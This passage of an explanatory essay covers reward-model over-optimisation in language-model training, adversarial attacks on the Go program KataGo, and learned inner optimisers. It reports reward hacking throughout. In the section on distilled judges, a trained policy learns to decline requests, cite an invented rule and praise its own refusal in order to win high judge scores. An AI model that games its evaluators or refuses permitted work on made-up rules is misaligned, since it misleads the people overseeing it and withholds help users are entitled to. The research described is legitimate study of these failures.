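Here α sets how quickly the gold score improves at first and β how quickly the gains shrink. (This β is unrelated to the one in the training objective.) The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates,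 and it predicted the results of their later experiment with up to 60,000 well.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy can't explain the fall, and Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training set, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

Larger proxies degraded more slowly. In reinforcement learning, α was almost the same for all sizes, while β fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew. A modest fall in β can make the peak much higher and delay it considerably, because the peak depends exponentially on β. For example, with invented values of α = 0.5 and β = 0.20, the gold score peaks at 0.90, at a KL divergence of 20 nats. With β = 0.15, it peaks at 1.55, at 106 nats.

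More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons gave no improvement over training once, whereas four times as many new comparisons helped substantially. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data.

Some other results were less expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalising KL divergence during training had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimisation pressure between methods, though it is a fair measure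 within one method.

The experiment measures only surrogate error. The gold model, which took the place of R, is a learned stand-in for people. Gao and colleagues say their set-up does not cover a second kind of over-optimisation, which comes from the mismatch between labels and what people intend. Their curves show where the judge's scores for a policy start to fall, but the quality of the answers might have peaked earlier.

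### How much optimisation the data can support

Four years later, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied the missing formula for data. Their theory treats answers as independent draws from a normal distribution of gold rewards with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. The developer has M comparisons, on pairs chosen without knowing anything about the rewards, and may move the policy by at most K nats. The gain in average gold reward over the starting policy then satisfies

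gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The proof sets two limits, and the lower one applies. The first comes from the KL budget. A starting policy that ignores the rewards earns the average reward. If the rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then by a standard inequality a policy within K nats of the starting policy can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2 over that average, for any positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

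The second limit comes from the data and would hold even with an unlimited KL budget. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so choosing an answer outside this set gains nothing on average. A policy can do no better than pick the best of the 2pM answers, and the highest of N normal draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 ln N) on average. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an answer with no data.

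Aouad and colleagues also show that a developer can get close to this limit by comparing every pair among about √(2M) answers, which uses the M comparisons and ranks all the answers. Choosing the highest-ranked answer that suits the prompt gains about σ√(2 ln(p√(2M))) when the KL budget allows it. Since the logarithm of √M is half the logarithm of M, this is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit for large M. The attainable gain therefore grows roughly as √min(log M, K). Random mistakes in the labels lower the guaranteed gain, but it still grows in this way.

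Under the formula, collecting ten times as many comparisons raises ln M by 2.3 and so supports about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence, whether the developer starts with a thousand comparisons or a million. In best-of-n sampling, that allows about ten times as many candidates. The gain grows slowly. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) from 3.21 to 3.55, or 11 per cent, and doubling it from there would take about 8 × 10²¹ comparisons.

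To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with 300 for each prompt. For each of 128 new prompts they generated 8,192 answers, used the proxy to choose the best of n for many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold score at any n. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, against 80.3 per cent for √M and 57.1 per cent for M.

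A line in log M, without the square root, did almost as well at 99.0 per cent, and statistical tests could not distinguish the two fits for that proxy. For the larger proxies with error-free labels, the form with the square root predicted significantly better. The fits were slightly worse when Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed a third of the labels. So there is strong evidence that returns to data are roughly logarithmic, but weaker evidence for the exact form.

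The law describes the height of the peak but not the fall beyond it. The proof's ideal proxy scores each answer at its expected gold reward given the data, much like Smith and Winkler's correction for the optimiser's curse. Optimising such a proxy harder never lowers the expected gold score. Real reward models fall short of this ideal, so a developer who exceeds the budget can end up with a lower gold score. Aouad and colleagues did not test human judges or policy training. Their policies chose among answers that a fixed model had already written, or changed the weights on those answers, whereas reinforcement learning can produce answers that the original model would almost never write.

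### Methods without a separate reward model

Some methods skip the reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rests on a piece of algebra. For a given reward r, the policy that maximises average reward minus β times the KL divergence gives each answer a probability proportional to

(its probability under the starting policy) × e^(r/β)

Solving for r gives β times the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities, plus a constant that is the same for every answer to the prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, so developers can fit the policy directly to the judge's choices. The probability ratio then acts as an implicit reward model, which means the policy itself contains the surrogate.

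Over-optimisation also remains. Rafailov and colleagues trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset. As the KL divergence increased, the trained models' win rate rose and then fell. Models with loose KL limits often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then got worse. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula fitted these curves with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. The smallest model deteriorated fastest, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO.

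This is puzzling at first, because DPO doesn't search for new answers that a reward model overrates. Rafailov and colleagues argue that the training objective leaves too much undetermined because it depends only on the two answers in each recorded pair. A policy can satisfy it by making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one loses more probability, and the objective doesn't control which unrecorded answers gain that probability.

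Among models of the same size, how often the implicit reward model agreed with the recorded choices also had no visible relation to how often the policy's summaries won. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (*Towards Bridging the Gap* (2026)) reports that a separate preference model classified pairs of newly generated answers more accurately than DPO's implicit reward model. In the same experiments, DPO worked consistently better when developers repeated it on fresh comparisons than when they used a fixed set.

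### Fresh comparisons between rounds

The reward model fails on answers unlike its training data, so an obvious remedy is to collect comparisons on the answers the policy now gives. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes the usual loop: fit a reward model to the comparisons, optimise the policy against it, have the judge compare new pairs of answers sampled from that policy, and repeat. It says that Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama series have used this approach.

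Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for it. Suppose a policy travels a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model each time and the same α and β throughout. Each round contributes (d/k)(α − β ln(d/k)), so the total is

d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

Using k rounds instead of one gains the developer βd ln k. The gain is 1.39βd for four rounds, and another four add only half that amount. The part of the error attributed to noise, which α reflects, does not shrink with more rounds. The formula must also fail for very large k, since the gain cannot grow without limit.

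In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, 70-million-parameter proxies and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 instructions. In the first round, the gold score collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, and fell below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL divergence. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

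Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Using only the newest ones also did much better than a single round, and since that kept the number of comparisons constant, the improvement must have come from their being fresh. The most reliable way to start each round was to return to the original policy and train it against the improved reward model. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, the damage from exploiting earlier reward models persisted even though the reward model had improved, and the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds.

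Updating more often can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter policy, using a reward model based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Their baseline collected all its comparisons from the starting policy. A second version retrained everything from scratch after every 25,600 comparisons, and a third updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64. The fourth also chose which answers to compare. It generated 16 answers to each prompt, used 100 small networks to predict the judge's choice for each pair, and sent the judge the pair on which their predictions varied most.

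The fourth version needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the baseline's result at 200,000. Earlier versions with frequent updates improved for a while and then collapsed. Adding a small positive constant to each training signal prevented this. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy without a reward model, but could not make this approach competitive.

Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold saving at a million comparisons. That figure depends on extending the baseline's curve to a billion comparisons, 5,000 times as many as they collected. The tenfold saving they measured is still striking next to Aouad and colleagues' law, under which ten times the data helps so little. The two results are compatible because the law assumes that developers choose all the pairs before learning anything about the rewards, while Asghari and colleagues kept choosing new pairs from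 a policy that was already improving.

Asghari and colleagues used a reward model as the judge and scored the final results with it. Wolf and colleagues did the same, so neither experiment can show whether the answers became better for people.

### AI judges and their smaller copies

Human comparisons are slow to collect, so developers increasingly use a large language model as the judge. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that the model being trained then optimises a compressed version of another model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots. Running a large judge on every answer during training takes a lot of compute. Developers can reduce this by distillation, which means training a small model to reproduce the large one's verdicts. The small judge (S) then imitates the large judge (R), which imitates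 people's opinions, which are themselves only a guide to whether an answer is good.

Many of these judges work from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one particular prompt, such as whether an answer to a physics question states the right units. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o as the reference judge. They gave each prompt, answer and criterion to a small language model. Without changing that model, they trained a simple classifier, which they call a probe, on its internal activations to predict GPT-4o's yes or no on whether the answer met the criterion. Labelling 500 answers to train the probe cost about $2.43.

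They then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on science questions. With a probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model as the judge, the policy's GPT-4o rubric score rose from 0.232 to 0.643. With an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote out its verdicts as the judge, the score reached 0.594 and judging took 10.7 times as long. The whole training run took only 1.26 times as long, because judging was one of several steps and ran in parallel.

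| Judge used in training | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed answers | GPT-4o's score for the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The agreement column gives macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights "yes" and "no" verdicts equally and has a maximum of 1. The probe that agreed best with GPT-4o produced the worst policy. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave many answers nearly the same high score. The training algorithm learns from differences in score between answers to the same prompt, so similar scores would give it little to learn from. As with the design surrogates that Ma and Zhao tested, accuracy on a fixed set did not predict the quality of the optimised result.

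Xie and colleagues ran two checks that did not rely on GPT-4o. In a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred the trained policy's answer to the original's in 72 out of 100 cases. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions with known answers, accuracy rose from 33.5 to 38.8 per cent. Both results suggest real improvement, though on a small scale.

A rubric can also introduce errors before any judge applies it. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that automatically written rubrics often miss important qualities, count the same quality several times, or score a quality in the wrong direction. A small judge that applies such a rubric perfectly will reproduce these faults. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes training a research agent's rubric judge on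 a stronger model's scores and explanations. It similarly reports that rubric quality often contributed more to agreement with human experts than judge quality did.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly what can happen as a small judge imitates the large one more closely. The large judge, used as the reference, was gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues distilled its scores into judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some scored immediately, while others first reasoned in writing, as the large judge did.

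Every policy trained against an immediate judge showed the usual over-optimisation. The small judge's scores rose, in most cases to the maximum, while the large judge's scores rose and then fell. Increasing the small judge's size delayed the fall but did not prevent it, and adding a KL penalty did not prevent it either. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge rubrics written by the large judge raised its agreement with the large judge from 87.8 to 89.7 on a scale where 100 is perfect, but the policy trained against it still over-optimised.

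Policies trained against judges that had learned to imitate the large judge's reasoning kept earning higher scores from the large judge throughout training. Agreement on a fixed test set again did not distinguish these judges from those that led to over-optimisation. A 4-billion-parameter judge trained on the large judge's reasoning scored 85.9, and the large judge rated the policies trained against it highly. An 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned but had never seen the large judge's reasoning scored 86.0, and the policies trained against it over-optimised.

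Liu and colleagues then read about 100 answers from one of the highly rated policies. The model consistently declined the request, cited an invented rule against it, and praised its own refusal. The small judge had become accurate enough that a policy trained against it could find answers that the large judge overrated too. The policy was now exploiting the mismatch between R and G instead of the one between S and R, so running the large judge again could not expose the error. Liu and colleagues rewrote the large judge's instructions several times to counter the trick, without success.

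The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time. This placed the 8-billion-parameter policy above several leading models of the time, although policies that Liu and colleagues trained from two other starting models did less well.

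## Inner optimisers that run on a learned proxy

A developer can send a trained language model's answers to the judge before anyone relies on them. The developer can't do this when a system runs on its learned proxy while in use, as the rocket's guidance system runs on simplified physics. Researchers have studied this most closely in Go programs, which choose every move by searching with a network that estimates who is winning.

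### A network and a search that train each other

Go has about 10^170 legal positions and around 250 possible moves per turn, so no program can follow every continuation to the end. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind built in 2017, chooses moves without doing this. DeepMind later applied the same method to chess and shogi with AlphaZero, and the strongest open-source Go programs train in much the same way.

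A single network takes a board position and returns a probability p for each legal move and a value v, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The search, called Monte Carlo tree search, starts from the current position and walks forward through imagined moves. At each step it takes the move with the highest

Q + c × p × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average value that earlier walks found after this move, n is the number of walks that took it, N is the number that passed through the position, and c is a constant. The second term steers the search towards moves that the network gives a high probability but few walks have tried. When a walk reaches a new position, the network scores it, and the program includes that score in the average for every move along the path. Each walk counts as one visit, and after a set number of visits the program usually plays the move with the most visits.

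During training the program plays itself. For each position it records π, the share of visits each move received, and z, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. It then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π ln p

The first part moves the value towards the result of the game, and the second moves the probabilities towards the search's choices. The improved network guides the next search better, so that search makes better choices for the network to imitate.

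The rules determine the true result of every finished game, so training needs no judge. But the long search (R) takes its scores from the surrogate network, so it isn't an independent standard as CFD is for a drag network. A longer search corrects the surrogate network where it can follow a line of play until the outcome is clear. Elsewhere it only averages more of the network's estimates, which doesn't help if they are all wrong in the same direction.

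The true result is also limited, because it comes from a game between two copies of one network. If neither copy can attack a certain kind of weak group, the player who owns the group often wins anyway, and the network learns to value such groups. The network also gets little training on positions that the copies rarely reach. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) used exact solvers on problems that ask whether a group of stones can escape capture. One problem depends on a rare manoeuvre in which a player lets the opponent capture several stones, then captures in return. An AlphaZero-style network rated one position in this problem at 0.99 for White, nearly a certain win, when the correct evaluation was the opposite. The paper suggests that such patterns may be too uncommon in the training data.

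### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues deliberately looked for errors of this kind by training an adversary to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They used AlphaZero's training method, except that the adversary played all its training games against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query that network but had no access to its weights.

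Training the first adversary took 0.13 per cent of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting KataGo to pass too early and end the game while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a rule against early passing, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in a rematch.

They trained a second adversary against the patched program, using about 14 per cent of KataGo's training compute. This adversary leads KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. Against KataGo without search, it won all 1,048 games. At 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is much stronger than the best humans, it won 97 per cent of games against the unpatched program. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer, it still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

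The adversary loses to amateurs, so it must beat KataGo by exploiting a specific error. In a typical loss, KataGo's network estimates its own side's chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game. The estimate often collapses one move before the adversary captures the ring, when it is too late to save the ring. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them.

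One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the attack from the adversary's game records. Playing on a public server without computer help, the expert won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and even won after giving it a nine-stone head start. In normal play, KataGo has the advantage. When Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, met KataGo in a three-game match in July 2026, Shin began each game with a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. Shin lost the first game badly but won the next two, as 이 (2026) reported in *'인간이 AI 이겼다' 신진서, 카타고에 역전 우승…공식 2점 접바둑 첫 2연승*.

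### Defences and the attacks that beat them

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions where a ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon won almost no games. Wang and colleagues trained it further against the updated KataGo, and it began to win again with a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. In one, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local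 rule for whether a group is safe, which might fail for large groups.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, with ring positions in training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023, with ring positions in training | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
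| KataGo, December 2023, with more such training | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, with later attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research. The rows don't reliably measure progress, because each adversary had a different amount of training. In every row the adversary wins with some form of the ring. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness in the December 2023 version, which they call the gift attack. KataGo gives away two stones, expecting to take one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids the recapture. This attack won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, but fewer against deeper search.

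The nine rounds had some effect. A new adversary, trained without seeing the intermediate versions, beat the final program in 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but in only 4 per cent at 4,096. The final program also beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much compute as training the program to resist them. The variants of the attack look much alike to a person, and a novice can learn the defence from a short explanation, but KataGo's network did not generalise smoothly from one variant to the next, even after many examples.

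Since the transformer had the same weakness, convolution can't be the cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause, because a program that only plays an equal opponent may never explore the positions that would expose its mistakes. Training against varied opponents or changing self-play itself might help. *GARIP* (2026) reports that a method built around a running average of the learner's past policies made programs for small games harder for newly trained opponents to beat. It has no results for Go or for programs that search, so it is only weak evidence that self-play causes the weakness.

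These experiments show that a program can play far above human level on average and still make errors that a modest search can find. Tests against ordinary opponents had not exposed the ring weakness, even though anyone can score a finished game exactly. The experiments don't show how often KataGo misjudges positions in ordinary games, because the adversaries searched for its worst errors.

### Imitating a slow deliberation

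Unlike games, most important questions have no final score. *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a version of AlphaZero's loop for such questions, called iterated amplification. A person splits a question that is too hard to answer directly into easier ones. Copies of a fast model answer these, and the person combines their answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer in one step. The person can handle harder questions with the improved model's help, and the cycle repeats. A second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, so people only have to demonstrate this for a sample of questions.

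If each question splits into ten and the process runs for five rounds, the final model imitates a deliberation that ends in 100,000 simple questions, which nobody could run in full for every query. The fast model is S, the assisted deliberation is R, and G is the conclusion people would reach with enough time and information to consider the question properly. Each round's R depends on the previous round's S, just as AlphaZero's search depends on its network, but this process has no equivalent of the finished games whose results correct both AlphaZero's search and its network.

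Errors can therefore build up quickly. Suppose the fast model gets 1 per cent of the simplest questions wrong, each harder question needs ten correct answers, and learning to imitate the person introduces a new error 1 per cent of the time. After the next round, 10.5 per cent of answers are wrong (1 − 0.99¹¹), and after one more round, 67 per cent are wrong.

Christiano's answer, which he calls reliability amplification, is redundancy. In the same example, if the person puts every subquestion to five models and takes the majority answer, the error rate stays at about 1.01 per cent however many rounds there are, provided the models make their mistakes independently. But models with the same training tend to fail on the same questions, and a majority vote can't correct an error that most of them share. Searching with ten million visits failed to protect KataGo for a similar reason.

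To address shared errors, Christiano turned to adversarial training, in which a second system searches for inputs that make the model fail badly. The Go results show that this search can take a lot of computation. Tseng and colleagues mention Christiano's relaxed adversarial training as one way to reduce it. This method lets the attacker describe a situation where the model would fail without having to construct it in full.

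Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested amplification on five algorithmic problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of points. A short program took the person's place and split each problem correctly. The model learned to solve the problems with at most a modest slowdown compared with training on the correct answers, so errors don't have to grow from round to round when the splitting is sound. People may not split problems as well, and a judgement that depends on seeing a whole argument could get lost when each person sees only part of it. This would be a reference error, and a perfect imitation of the deliberation would preserve it.

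### Objectives that nobody wrote

In AlphaZero, programmers wrote the search and training produced the estimates it uses. Training might also produce a network that runs its own search, for an objective that no programmer chose. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls this a mesa-optimiser. To meet the paper's definition, the network must search internally for options that score well on an objective it represents, so a bottle cap doesn't qualify even though it keeps water in a bottle.

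This arrangement also has three levels, with the designers' intention as G, the training objective as R, and the inner objective as S. However, training selects a network by its behaviour and never compares the two objectives directly. Engineers usually can't read an inner objective the way they can read a drag network's prediction, so they can't calculate the difference between S(x) and R(x).

Hubinger and colleagues use a simple model to explain why training might favour inner search. They measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining options. Training has P bits to spend, and the network will face N situations that each need different behaviour. To make the network capable of x bits of search in each situation, training must spend f(x) bits. It spreads the rest over the N situations, so the total optimisation in each is

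(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose each bit of inner search takes 100 bits of training to build. If training is spread evenly over N situations, building that search removes 100/N bits of tuning from each situation and adds one bit of search, which is worthwhile if N is above 100. A factory robot that repeats fifty movements would therefore do better with tuned habits, while a robot that works in thousands of different homes would do better with search. Training that favours short programs may also lead to search, because a general method for solving mazes takes less space to describe than a list of every turn in one long maze.

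A network that does search needs a way to score its options, and the training objective may be slow to compute. Hubinger and colleagues use evolution as an analogy. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but a child avoids stubbing its toe because it hurts. A child who cared only about reproduction would have to work out that an injured toe slightly lowers the chance of having children twenty years later. Pain evolved as a proxy that makes this calculation unnecessary. Training might likewise produce an inner objective that is quick to evaluate, leaving the network more time to compare plans.

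Training can favour a controller that uses a proxy even when the proxy is wrong about many plans. Suppose a controller has time to score either 20 plans on the training objective or 1,000 plans on a quicker proxy, and both scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The best of the 20 plans scores 1.87 on average on the training objective. The plan with the highest proxy score of the 1,000 averages 3.24 times the correlation between the two scores on that same objective. Training therefore favours the proxy if the correlation is above about 0.58. If the correlation later falls to 0.2 in a new environment, the controller's chosen plans will average only 0.65 on the training objective.

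Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose inner objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to collect dust is to clean the floor, so the robot scores well. In a home with potted plants, it may vacuum up the soil.

Limits on computing time make inner search less likely, because search is slow. But if a network searches anyway, the limits make it more likely to optimise a proxy that is quick to compute, even where a network pursuing the training objective itself would perform better without the limits. Hubinger and colleagues therefore describe a penalty on computing time as "a double-edged sword".

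Manheim sorts the failures by how the inner optimiser relates to the process that built it. Some failures come from a mistake that both share. The ring attack is one of these, since KataGo's training games had not taught it that rings were weak. When the two differ, Manheim tentatively distinguishes three cases:

- The inner optimiser is more capable than the outer one's model of it. It can then find ways of scoring well that the outer optimiser did not anticipate, much as language models find answers that a judge overrates.
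- It uses a simpler model and makes a mistake that the outer optimiser could have avoided. A rocket's guidance system might treat air density as constant, although the design simulation includes its changes.
- It has different goals or a different model, without being simply better or worse. For example, a heating controller might read a thermometer near the floor while its designers judge the room by one on the wall.

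The first kind of failure is the hardest to test for, because the tests depend on the same model that the inner optimiser has outgrown. Checks against a better model before release can catch the second kind. To fix the third, the team first has to notice that the controller and its designers are measuring different things.

### Whether training produces inner search

This matters less if ordinary training rarely produces inner search. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, an essay from 2022, argues that the case for inner search confuses short programs with fast ones. Human programmers like short programs and often write a search because it takes little code. Gradient descent, the usual training method for neural networks, adjusts a network whose size and number of steps are already fixed. In the essay's example, the network has 50 sequential steps and 100 kilobytes of working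 memory. A search would use up computation that could have gone into better direct responses, and being short would give it little or no advantage.

The essay allows for exceptions. An agent that has to solve randomly generated mazes may have no shortcut, so training could well teach it to search. The argument also applies only to processes that compare many candidates, so a network could still pursue a goal as a thermostat does, by reacting to the difference between the current state and a target.

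Much of the dispute that followed was about what counts as search. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replied that search means any general method that takes in a problem and returns a good solution. People solve hard problems by finding subproblems and analogies, and may consider only a few complete plans. This is search in Wentworth's sense and could run on limited compute, but in the essay's terms it would be "not very search-like". A network that compares fewer plans exploits the errors in its proxy less, but it can still do harm if it pursues the wrong goal.

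Experiments now show that some trained networks do plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Its designers gave it no search procedure or model of the game. The researchers could use its internal activations to identify the routes along which it would later push the boxes, and when they altered these activations, its moves changed to match. The way its plans formed resembled a search running forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at once, and it played better when given extra computation steps before moving. Sokoban has mistakes that a player can't undo and few shortcuts, so the result fits the essay's exception for mazes.

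In a less specialised example, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Before writing the second line, the model had already activated candidate words for its end, such as "rabbit" to rhyme with "grab it". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The model was planning a few words ahead with a small number of candidates, which is much narrower than a broad search over actions. Neither experiment was designed to look for an inner objective that conflicted with the training objective, and neither found one.

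Designers can also reduce the need for inner search by writing the search themselves, as Hubinger and colleagues suggest, and training a model only to predict the training objective. They then know what the search is maximising and can measure the model's error wherever they can obtain the true score. But the training data still don't determine what the model will predict in unfamiliar situations. KataGo, which has a hand-written search and a network trained to predict the winner, made this kind of mistake about rings.

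## Correcting the cheap model during the search: trust regions

Engineers designing a wing can pause the search, run the slow simulation on the current design, and correct the fast model before continuing, whereas a Go program has to choose its next move with the network it already has. Many teams run the slow simulation only before the search, to train the fast model, and afterwards, to check the winning design.

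Sperry and colleagues trained one network to predict RANS results directly and another to add a correction to the panel method's prediction. On test aircraft, the direct network's drag error was 12.1 per cent and the corrected panel method's was 7.1 per cent. They then used each model to optimise an aircraft with 152 design variables. When they ran RANS on the two final designs, the drag errors were 45.7 and 17.5 per cent respectively. In a problem with 52 variables, an optimiser using the uncorrected panel method produced a design with a predicted drag coefficient of 0.0019. RANS gave 0.0402, about three times the RANS drag of the design produced using the direct network. The learned correction helped, but it was trained on a fixed sample of aircraft and was not updated as the search moved away from them.

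### One round of the method

A trust-region method corrects the model again each time the search moves. Numerical analysts had long used trust regions with simple quadratic approximations, which they relied on only within a certain radius of the current point. In 1998, Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues extended the idea to any cheap engineering model in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*. If lower scores are better, one round goes as follows:

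1. Run the reference at the current design x to get its score, R(x), and its slope, or gradient.
2. Correct the cheap model so that its score and slope at x equal the reference's. Call the corrected model a.
3. Search a for the best design within a set radius of x. Call the result y.
4. Run the reference once at y.
5. Divide the actual improvement by the predicted one:

r = (R(x) − R(y)) / (R(x) − a(y))

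6. Move to y if its reference score is lower than that of x, and otherwise stay at x. Shrink the radius if r is below 0.10, enlarge it if r is above 0.75, and otherwise leave it about the same.

Those two thresholds are typical values that users can change. Accepting a design and resizing the radius are separate decisions. If a step achieves 5 per cent of the predicted improvement, the method keeps the new design but searches a smaller region next time. If a step achieves more than the model predicted, the radius grows even though the prediction was wrong, because the model still led to a better design. The radius changes with the result of each reference run, unlike the limit on KL divergence that developers of language models usually fix in advance.

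The method only moves to designs with a lower reference score, so errors in the cheap model can waste reference runs but can't make the final design score worse on R than the first one.

The search in step 3 can itself be a trust-region search, using a model that takes even less computation. In a version by Alexandrov and colleagues, the inner search fits a quadratic to the corrected cheap model, minimises it within a smaller radius, and checks the result against the cheap model. It repeats this until the small steps add up to about the radius of the outer search, and only then runs the reference. The cheap model checks the quadratic just as the reference checks the cheap model, and engineers can add more levels in the same way.

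When a design fails the check against the reference, searching again within a smaller radius avoids a problem that can arise from trying a point halfway back along the line to x. The inner search may have followed a curved path. Its first step went downhill on the reference, but the straight line from x to the end of the path may go uphill from the start.

A low ratio can also be a reason to change models. Alexandrov and colleagues suggest switching to a more accurate model when predictions are poor, and trying one that needs less computation when they are very good.

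### An example with three parabolas

Suppose a design has one variable, x, and the three levels score it as follows, with lower scores better:

- reference: R(x) = (x − 3)²
- cheap model: ½(x − 1)²
- goal: G(x) = (x − 4)²

Minimising the cheap model alone would give x = 1, where R is 4.

The trust-region search starts at x = 0 with a radius of 6. The reference has a score of 9 and a slope of −6 there, while the cheap model has a score of 0.5 and a slope of −1. An additive correction adds the difference in score, 8.5, and the difference in slope times the distance moved, −5x. The corrected model is

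a(x) = ½(x − 1)² + 8.5 − 5x = ½x² − 6x + 9

and its minimum is at x = 6.

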